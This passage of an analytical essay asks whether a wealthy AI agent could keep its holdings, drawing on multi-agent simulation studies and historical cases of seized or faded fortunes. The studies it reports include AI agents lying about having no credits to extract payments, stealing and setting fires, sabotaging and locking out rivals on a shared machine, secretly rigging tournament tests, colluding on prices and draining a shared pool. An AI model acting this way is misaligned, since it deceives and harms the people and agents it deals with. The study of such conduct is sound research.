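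In the mixed town, two Gemini agents called Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Only 24 of the crimes were thefts, so thieves took at most 240 credits in 15 days. By the formula given earlier, a Gini coefficient of 0.59 among three survivors means that the richest had about 90% of the survivors' combined credits. Akkil and colleagues don't report how much of this gap came from theft. With so few survivors, a change in one agent's balance could also shift the coefficient a lot.

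The agents' behavior seemed to depend on their neighbors as well as their model. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. By contrast, a Claude agent called Kade committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, but in the mixed town it threatened Flora and stole from it twice after Flora had burned Kade's home. Flora kept setting fires. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw similar overall outcomes, but their figures come from one run of each. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

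The Claude agents had no recorded crimes, but they sometimes lied to get credits. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it 1 credit, when it still had credits in the town's accounts. If anyone paid, this was theft by deceit in the sense used here. The reviewers flagged 18 of these false pleas, but there were fewer separate attempts, because a story told to five agents counts five times. They also flagged 11 messages from openly declared experiments in deception. All 29 messages came from about six episodes.

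Agents were bad at buying support. In the Grok town, they offered to trade favours for votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the recipient returned the money. A rich agent would therefore have had trouble buying protection from these agents.

### Blocking crime and punishing it

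Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town as CoordX World to find out what enforcement would change. They ran it 79 times with Grok agents, for two or three simulated days each time. They had a conflict of interest because they were testing software they had designed themselves, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the data.

The software can check each action before it takes effect and refuse forbidden ones. In the 18 runs where it blocked all crimes, it refused 341 attempts and no crime succeeded. This is expected if the software works and the agents have no way to attack it. Real agents might look for flaws in it, as they have in other security systems.

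Blocking also has to cover every harmful act. In a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. Ending crime did not guarantee survival either, since one crime-free population still collapsed for lack of energy.

Punishment worked less well. In one study, victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere. When the outcome depended on witnesses, 42% of reports succeeded and agents committed 154 crimes in five runs. When the judge could consult a signed record of every action, 92% succeeded and agents committed 118 crimes. But penalized agents typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time.

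One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its profile, copied from Emergence World, included instructions to create conflict, with physical confrontation as one suggested method. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as a loss. The profile alone doesn't explain Anchor's behaviour, because an agent with the same profile, running on Gemini, committed only three of the 237 crimes in Emergence World's mixed town.

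The penalties were also too weak to deter an agent that cared only about its score. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's pay, and a proven report took away 210. Even if every report succeeded, victims or witnesses would have had to report more than 38% of these crimes to make them a net loss. The researchers set the success rate at 49% for reports of intimidation without the signed record, which raised the required reporting rate to 78%. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, which was too few in either case.

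The experiment is therefore poor evidence that punishment can't deter AI agents. Among the nine agents other than Anchor, crimes fell from 28 to 11 when proof was certain. The instructions also told them that proof was certain, so the warning may have caused the drop. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another study in which harsher punishments lowered simulated crime rates.

Reporting a crime was risky. In the study where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. If agents expect this for helping a victim, they have a good reason not to get involved, which makes it less likely that uninvolved agents will protect property by acting against thieves.

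Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review suggest enforceable deals work better. In one, contracts and mediators sustained much more cooperation than repeated dealings or reputation. In another, a market of 18 agents did better with a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade than with costly punishments or a court. These results fit Salib and Goldstein's case for enforceable contracts better than the hope that agents will respect property without outside help.

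### When the judge is a rival

In their final study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. One organisation, which included Anchor, ran the platform that blocked crimes and judged reports. As long as it ran the platform honestly, no crimes took place.

The researchers then programmed it to cheat. It allowed its own agents' crimes, deleted them from the record and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes in five runs. Agents made 42 complaints about its organisation, and the platform rejected all of them. It upheld all 55 false reports and penalised an innocent agent each time. When each organisation instead checked every action for itself, the same tricks led to no crimes or false convictions.

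A script did the cheating, so this is not evidence that an AI agent would choose to corrupt a court. But a leading agent could do the same if it or its principal ran the platform where its rivals traded. Its holdings would then be much safer than theirs.

The victims did not unite against the cheating organisation, though the models of coalitions might suggest they would. They complained more on the second day than on the first, even though no complaint had succeeded. They tried to retaliate about as rarely as agents under the honest platform, and no agent proposed expelling anyone from the cheating organisation. Two simulated days may have been too short for them to organise, and a different AI model might have responded differently.

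Most crimes in CoordX World were intimidation, which takes nothing from the victim. The study is therefore more informative about enforcement than about robbery.

### Three agents on one machine

Agents may also fight when nobody has suggested it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the conflict that led to the malware mentioned earlier. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. They didn't know about one another at first, and at most one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

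Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In many episodes, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out of the machine. This was expropriation in the sense used here because each agent had permission to use the machine, though none owned it.

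With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But some agents running on Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview first locked the others out, then later let them back in. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

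A late truce is good enough when the winner can restore the loser's access. It might not be enough if the winner had already spent the loser's money or published the loser's model weights. These agents also had no fortune to gain, and each was dealing with copies of itself, so truces between rival companies' agents may be harder to reach.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the Rust language looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. It won, and the other two gave up their tasks.

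The losers kept to this agreement although nobody enforced it, which is some evidence that agents can settle without fighting. But they also abandoned what they had been asked to do, under rules that their rival had helped make unfavorable to them. A rich agent that negotiates badly could lose a lot this way without anyone robbing it.

Agents that share a model also tend to make the same choice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time. If most rich agents ran on a few models, respect for property might hold for a long time and then fail everywhere at once. This similarity could also help agents act together. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and other agents without one still matched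 prices to the penny.

### An agent that nobody can stop

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested how agents behave when one of them cannot be punished. Four agents draw from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. One agent, the "king", moves last and may take everything left in the pool. It takes only from the pool, not from its rivals' holdings.

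Each agent scores 1 point for every $3 it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. If all four take $15, each scores 20 points, 5 for the money it took and 15 for the $60 left over, and the pool recovers fully. If the king takes the $75 left by the others, it scores 25 points that round and nothing afterwards. If it waited until the last round to do this, it would score 20 points in each of the first 11 rounds and 25 in the last, for a total of 245.

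GPT-4o-mini nevertheless took an average of 96% of what was left, and the pool lasted only one round. With GPT-5, the pool never survived to the end of games with a dominant agent, although it always did when the four agents had equal power. Across the eleven models in the study, the survival rate fell by up to 87.3% in those games.

GPT-4o did much better. Its pool survived in all five runs. In the run that Borah shows, the king took very little until the final round, then took a large share. This is the last-period problem described earlier, except that the king has a strong reason to wait because it profits from the pool's growth.

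The greediest kings thus hurt themselves and everyone else. An agent may rob others because it plans badly, even when restraint would leave it better off. More capable agents may make this mistake less often, but they could also be better at recognising when robbery would benefit them.

### Fortunes, defences and raids

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent could build up a fortune, spend part of it on protection and then survive years of raids. In one of its games, agents choose each turn how much to invest in production and how much in military strength.

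An attacker wins if it has more military blocks than the defender. Each side then loses as many military blocks as the defender had, and the attacker can steal one production block for each military block it has left. An attacker with 10 military blocks loses 4 and can steal 6 against a defender with 4, but loses 9 and can steal only 1 against a defender with 9. If both kinds of block are equally valuable, the attacker gains more than it loses only when the defender has less than half as many military blocks. A rich agent can therefore make itself a poor target by keeping at least half as many military blocks as its strongest rival.

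Agents attacked more when they could see their neighbours' resources, but more of them also coexisted. When agents could announce their next attack, extinction became less likely, although fighting continued. Some lied about their plans even without permission. Bhandary and colleagues were mainly interested in deception and in whether agents would exhaust a shared environment, and they deliberately misled the agents about whether it could recover. The game could be used to study rich agents' security, but that was not its purpose.

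| Experiment | What agents could build up | How they could protect it | What a rival could take | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Food and land | By fighting back with fixed strength, or by submitting to a stronger agent | Food or land | Often several weeks of simulated time |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Energy | No direct way | A victim's energy, by killing it | Up to 1,000 steps |
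| Akkil and colleagues | Credits | No direct way | Up to 10 credits at a time | 15 days |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Credits and influence | By reporting crimes, in some runs | Up to 40 credits at a time in most runs | Two or three simulated days |
| Anthropic (shared machine) | Only their work on the program | By blocking rivals | Access to the machine | Four hours |
| Borah | Points | Not needed | The shared pool, but not others' points | Up to 12 rounds |
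| Bhandary and colleagues | Production blocks | With military blocks | Production blocks | Many turns |

None of these experiments lets a leader compound its wealth into a large fortune and invest in better defences while rivals keep trying to rob it. They also don't show whether thieves prefer rich victims. Agents in Emergence World could see roughly how many credits others had, but none of the study's eleven measures relates thefts to the victim's wealth.

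Under the repeated-game condition discussed earlier, agents should respect property when there is little to steal. The absence of theft among Claude agents who could take at most 10 credits therefore doesn't show that they would refrain from stealing a large sum. Incentives don't easily explain the crimes either, since many brought the offender little or nothing. Both the honesty and the crimes probably depended more on the models' training and instructions than on a calculation of gains and losses.

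A rich agent therefore can't judge its safety by how most agents behave. In the two simulated towns with the most detailed records, one or two agents out of ten committed nearly all the crimes. If a rich agent had hundreds of rivals that ran on many models and followed instructions it couldn't see, it would have to expect a few of them to act like Anchor or Flora.

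## How secure have the holdings of human winners been?

People and states have defended what they won for millennia, far longer than any experiment with AI agents has run. All three views draw on that history, mostly through a few vivid cases, but scholars have also tried to measure how long power and wealth last.

### Great powers

Great powers have no court or police force above them, so they are probably the closest human parallel to agents that nobody polices. Many historians and foreign-policy analysts think no state can dominate the others for long. According to The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014), the conventional wisdom is that vast accumulations of power always collapse because resistance eventually succeeds. Napoleon, a standard example, beat one coalition after another until Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria all fought him at once.

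Political scientists call this resistance "balancing". States balance against a leader by forming alliances to check it, building up their own forces or copying its methods. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) object in *The Balance of Power in World History* that nearly all the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe. They examine eight cases from elsewhere or earlier, including the ancient Middle East, India, China, Rome and pre-Columbian America. They count a state as dominant if it achieves political and military control over most of the states around it, so Rome qualifies even though it never subdued Parthia. In these cases, they write, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony", meaning domination by one state.

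Kaufman and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why other states fail to stop a leading one. States far from the leader prefer to let the leader's neighbours do the fighting, and some states join the leader for a share of the spoils. Early on, it may be unclear which rising state is the real danger, so an alliance against one can clear the way for another. The leader can also bribe its enemies' officials. Copying the leader's army or tax system is hard too, though it sounds easier than fighting, because such reforms take power from people at home, who resist them.

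The dominant powers in these regions did fall in the end. The table gives rough dates.

| Dominant power | Length of dominance | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria | 130 years | Struggles over the throne, then a joint attack by Babylonians and Medes |
| Persia | 200 years | Conquest by Macedon, a new power on its border |
| Maurya India | 100 years | Provinces broke away, and a general killed the last ruler |
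| Qin China | 15 years | Revolts inside the empire |
| Rome | 600 years in the west | Civil wars and invasions |
| Aztecs | 90 years | Spanish invaders with many local allies |
| Ming China | 270 years | Rebels took the capital, then the Manchus conquered the country |

Assyria comes closest to the conventional story, but even there the attackers succeeded only after civil war had begun within the empire. In China, the Qin dynasty lost everything, but its dominant position survived under the Han dynasty, which ruled most of the same territory within a few years.

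Newcomers matter a lot in this list. Macedon, the Spanish and the Manchus all came from the edge of the existing system or from outside it. Newcomers may also explain why Europe was different. Kaufman and colleagues discuss a theory that Russia and the United States entered European politics from its margins and kept restoring the balance when a state at the centre threatened to dominate.

Eight cases are enough to refute a general law that a leader will be stopped, but because they deliberately leave out modern Europe, they can't give the odds. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed this book and three others and concluded that at most a weak form of balance-of-power theory could be saved. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Nexon explains that the weak form separates states' behavior from outcomes, so states may try to balance against a leader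 and still fail. Agents that see a rich rival pulling ahead could also try to stop it and fail.

### Fortunes that fade

Private fortunes have usually not lasted as long as empires. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) followed the Forbes 400, a magazine's yearly list of the richest Americans, from 1982 to 2014. Only 34 people from the first list were still on the last one. When descendants are counted, 69 of the original families remained, with 39% of the list's total wealth. On average, the families on any year's list held less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later.

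Arnott and colleagues estimate that the average family from 1982 nevertheless became about six times as rich by 2014. But the fortune needed to get onto the list rose about 20-fold, from $75 million to $1.52 billion. A family that started with exactly $75 million and grew at the average rate would have had $450 million, less than a third of what it needed. Newcomers with new businesses would have passed it without taking any of its wealth.

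Spending, taxes and mistakes still held the old families back. A fund with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds would have grown 28-fold over the same period if its owner had paid no taxes and spent nothing. Arnott and colleagues list ten reasons rich families fall behind: low returns, fees, income taxes, bad investments, charity, rising expectations, division among heirs, estate taxes, legal battles and plain spending. The list does not include seizure by a rival. If, for illustration, a family earns 5% a year and each of the ten takes away 1%, its wealth shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years.

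The older fortunes declined faster. The paper measures the wealth of the ten richest families of 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968 against average US income per person. By that measure, their wealth halved every 8 to 13 years, and the Rockefeller fortune fell by 97% between 1918 and 2014.

These figures exaggerate the decline. The Rockefeller calculation compares the whole fortune of 1918 with the holdings of the one family member still on the Forbes list, although there were hundreds of Rockefellers by then. If a fortune passed intact to 200 equal heirs, each share would look like a 99.5% loss. Selection also exaggerates the decline, because the ten richest families of any year include some near the peak of a lucky run. Their average rank would tend to fall even if none of them did anything foolish.

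The richest families of 1982 did better than their predecessors. Eight of the top ten were still on the list in 2014, six of them in the top ten, and on average their wealth kept pace with income per person. Arnott and colleagues credit an exceptional rise in share and bond prices, which they don't expect to last. The result would also fit with large leads becoming more durable. Atkeson and Irie note that the share of US wealth held by the very richest was high in the 1920s, fell to a low around 1980 and has risen substantially since. Wealth has therefore become more concentrated since then, even though the names at the top kept changing.

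### Six centuries in Florence

A family can drop off a list of the very richest and still be comfortable for a long time. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) tests whether people in Florence whose surnames had the highest earnings in 1427 still earned more in 2011. It compares a tax survey from 1427 with the city's tax records for 2011 and matches people by surname. The matched data cover about 800 surnames and 52,000 present-day taxpayers.

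"Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run: Florence 1427-2011" found that families' economic advantages persisted slightly across nearly six centuries. If people with one surname earned 10% more than people with another in 1427, those with the first surname earn about 0.4% more now (an elasticity of about 0.04). People whose supposed ancestors were at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn 5% more than people whose supposed ancestors were at the 10th. For property wealth, the gap is 12%.

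These gaps are small, but any gap is surprising after some 20 generations. If each generation passed on half of its proportional advantage, only about a millionth of the original advantage would remain. For 0.04 of it to remain, each generation would have to pass on about 85%. The rate probably changed over time, since Barone and Mocetti find much less movement between rich and poor in the 15th century than today.

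Descendants of the top third were also less likely than others to end up in the bottom third, a sign of a "glass floor". Some surnames stayed over-represented in elite occupations such as law, banking and medicine, which may be one way families kept their position.

A shared surname doesn't prove descent, since some of today's taxpayers may come from unrelated families that moved to the city later. To check this, Barone and Mocetti shuffled the surnames at random a million times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Families that died out or left Florence are a harder problem because they aren't in the 2011 records. Several tests suggested that their absence made little difference, though a larger effect can't be ruled out from the data.

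The study can't show that anyone kept the same house or the same money for six centuries. Florence went through major upheavals in that time, and it seems more likely that many families lost wealth and rebuilt it.

### When the wealth goes and the advantage stays

Emancipation wiped out the wealth that slaveholders in the American South held in enslaved people. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those that had owned more slaves lost substantially more wealth by 1870, but their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had done so completely by 1940.

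Ager and colleagues think that marriage and connections to other elite families may have helped. An earlier version of the paper reports that the sons married into other former slaveholding families. The war had destroyed one kind of wealth, but these families still knew people who could offer a good job, a loan or a rich spouse. Inherited business skills don't seem to have been the main reason.

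The same thing can happen to an agent. In the earlier example, two agents start with 100 units each, and one grows at 30% a year because of better methods while the other grows at 20%. Suppose a thief takes 60 units from the faster agent on the first day. The victim has 40 units left against its rival's 100, but if nobody robs it again, it overtakes the rival in the 12th year. If the thief also copies the methods and sells them to the rival, both grow at 30% and the victim never catches up.

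Which loss is worse depends on where the agent's income comes from. An agent can recover from an empty account if it earns money because customers trust it or because its principal is rich and well connected. If its only advantage was a large stock of chips, losing them removes that advantage.

### Rulers who took from the rich

Winners who suddenly lost almost everything have more often lost it to a ruler than to a business rival. The Knights Templar, for example, were a religious order of soldiers who had also become bankers. They held land across Europe, and the French crown kept its treasury at their house in Paris. On 13 October 1307, King Philip IV, who was short of money and in debt to them, had Templars arrested all over France on charges of heresy. The pope dissolved the order in 1312.

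Historians still argue over how far Philip believed the charges. Greed is at least a plausible motive, since he had expelled France's Jews and seized their property the year before. The pope gave most of the Templars' land to a rival order, the Hospitallers, though the French crown extracted large payments from them. In Portugal and Aragon, much of the property went to new orders that local kings set up. Because the Templars' land was spread across many kingdoms, Philip could not take all of it, but the order itself did not survive.

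The order had castles and soldiers, but most of its military strength had been in the eastern Mediterranean, where it had lost its last mainland strongholds in 1291. Any holder would have been insecure in its position in France, where it was rich, fairly defenceless and no longer obviously useful, and its protector, the pope, was too weak to stand up to the king.

Governments took foreign companies' property on a much larger scale in the 1960s and 1970s. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of forced divestment in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting more than 1,500 firms. These acts peaked in the mid-1970s and had almost stopped by the mid-1980s. Unlike the Bolsheviks under War Communism, most of these governments targeted particular firms, especially oil and mining companies, and left others alone.

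Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, explained this exposure with what he called the "obsolescing bargain". Suppose a mine would bring in 20 units a year after running expenses, and a foreign company needs at least 10 of them to justify building it. Before construction, the government has to promise the company 10 or more. Once the mine exists, the company will keep running it for anything above zero, because it can't move the mine elsewhere. The government can now demand far more than it agreed to, or learn to run the mine and take it over. The same commitment problem appears in the theory of war, where the threat is military force rather than taxation.

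Chile's Congress voted unanimously in 1971 to nationalise the country's largest copper mines. President Salvador Allende then deducted past "excess profits" from the compensation, which left the two biggest American owners with nothing for their main mines. The military overthrew him in 1973, and its government later agreed to pay the companies but kept the mines under state ownership.

Companies whose value lay in knowledge were safer than mining companies, because a government that seized a computer maker's local office got little without the engineers elsewhere. An agent is similarly safe if what makes it productive runs on servers its host can't reach. But an agent that has built up years of data and customer accounts on one cloud platform is more like a mining company, because the platform's owner can raise its prices, or shut the agent out and offer the same service itself.

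### Tying the ruler's hands

A ruler who can take anything may find it hard to borrow. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that England solved this problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II. Before then, Charles I had seized merchants' bullion from the Tower of London in 1640, and Charles II had stopped repaying his bankers in 1672.

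After 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and Parliament gained much more control over spending. Kings later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament had removed two kings within 40 years, so a third would have had reason to take its objections seriously. Many of the government's lenders sat in Parliament or had friends there, and could block a default.

According to North and Weingast, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, as lenders became willing to finance a long war with France. The government paid 14% interest on a long-term loan in 1693 and 3% in the 1730s. By giving up the power to seize money, the government gained access to far more of it than its predecessors had ever seized.

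Critics dispute both the timing and the cause. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no break at 1688 in private returns on land and other assets, which suggests that ordinary property had long been safe. The political scientist David Stasavage argued that the new institutions reassured lenders mostly when the Whigs, the party closest to them, were in power.

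Clark's evidence seriously weakens the claim that the revolution of 1688 made property in general secure. It weakens the narrower claim that lending to the crown became safer by less. If Stasavage is right, the formal rules protected lenders only because lenders had political influence. Such rules would then offer little protection to a rich agent with no legal rights and no vote, though its principal may have both.

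### What did the taking

The four kinds of loss have rough equivalents among agents.

| Cause of loss | Human cases | Closest equivalent among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Assyria's fall; Napoleon's defeat | Theft or sabotage by other agents |
| Rulers | The Templars; Chile's copper mines; estate taxes | A court freezes the funds, or a principal or cloud provider closes the account |
| Heirs | Divided and squandered fortunes; wars of succession | A successor model with different goals, or copies that break away |
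| Markets | Families overtaken on the Forbes list | Better models and cheaper computing |

Heirs and markets gradually reduced most of the private fortunes. Rulers seized wealth less often, but they could take nearly everything at once. Private rivals caused almost none of the losses, but this does not show that rich agents have little to fear from one another. The Rockefellers lived in a country whose police and courts would have imprisoned another oil magnate for robbing them.

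The great powers had no such protection. Rivals were a much bigger danger to them, though mostly after quarrels at home had weakened the powers. A rich agent with a bank account and a principal is therefore more like a Rockefeller, and one with a cryptocurrency wallet and no principal is more like Assyria.

### Where agents differ from people

Unlike people, AI agents needn't die. They have no children to divide their estates, and they needn't want a more expensive life as they get richer. An agent could therefore avoid at least six of the ten drains on family wealth: charity, rising expectations, division among heirs, estate taxes, fights over the estate and heirs' spending. If the remaining four each took 1% a year, a 5% return would become 1% growth, and the fortune would double in 70 years rather than halve in 14, as it would with all ten drains.

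This favours lasting leads, but less than one might expect. If total wealth grew by 2% a year, the agent's share would still shrink, and the agent would gradually fall in the rankings, as the families of 1982 did. The principal may also withdraw the profits, which would deplete the agent's holdings much as a spendthrift heir would. Newcomers can still overtake an immortal owner, and new AI models arrive far more often than new great powers did.

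An AI agent that restores itself from a backup keeps its skills, so it may be able to rebuild its fortune as the Southern families did, although a backup doesn't contain the kind of goodwill that may have helped them. But a thief can copy those skills too, whereas an invader couldn't quickly acquire the Roman army's training.

A conquered province strengthens an empire only if someone can govern it, but the governor may rebel, a problem that broke several empires. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that power accumulates more easily when rulers have better ways to administer what they conquer. An AI agent could also avoid this problem by putting copies of itself in charge. If the copies kept the same goals, a large lead would be much harder to overturn from within, as in the earlier argument about lock-in.

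Shared goals may help the leader's enemies too. The states around Assyria or Qin each wanted a neighbour to bear the losses of resisting. A thousand copies of one agent wouldn't care which of them bore the losses, as long as resisting served their common goal. So a leader facing many small rivals would be less safe than a human ruler in the same position if most of those rivals were copies of a single agent. But copies also share weaknesses, so either side could lose all of its copies to a single trick.

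Speed mostly makes holdings less secure. Europe took more than a decade to defeat Napoleon, and it could lose several wars first because he couldn't conquer everyone in a day. The brothers who trapped the Ethereum trading bots needed 12 seconds, which leaves allies no time to help, and courts need months. If agents can attack only slowly, for instance because holdings are in banks and guarded data centres, speed may instead favour the leader, whose advantage could grow faster than its rivals can agree on a response.

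The last difference is who enforces the rules. Over the past century, rich families in stable countries have mostly dealt with courts that did not compete with them for business. Philip IV owed the Templars money and controlled the officials who arrested them. A cloud company that ran its own agents would have a similar conflict of interest, as the cheating organisation in CoordX World did. Today a cloud company's customers can sue it or move to another provider. If North and Weingast are right, English lenders were protected by their ability to punish the party that held power, and agents don't have that ability unless their principals use it on their behalf.
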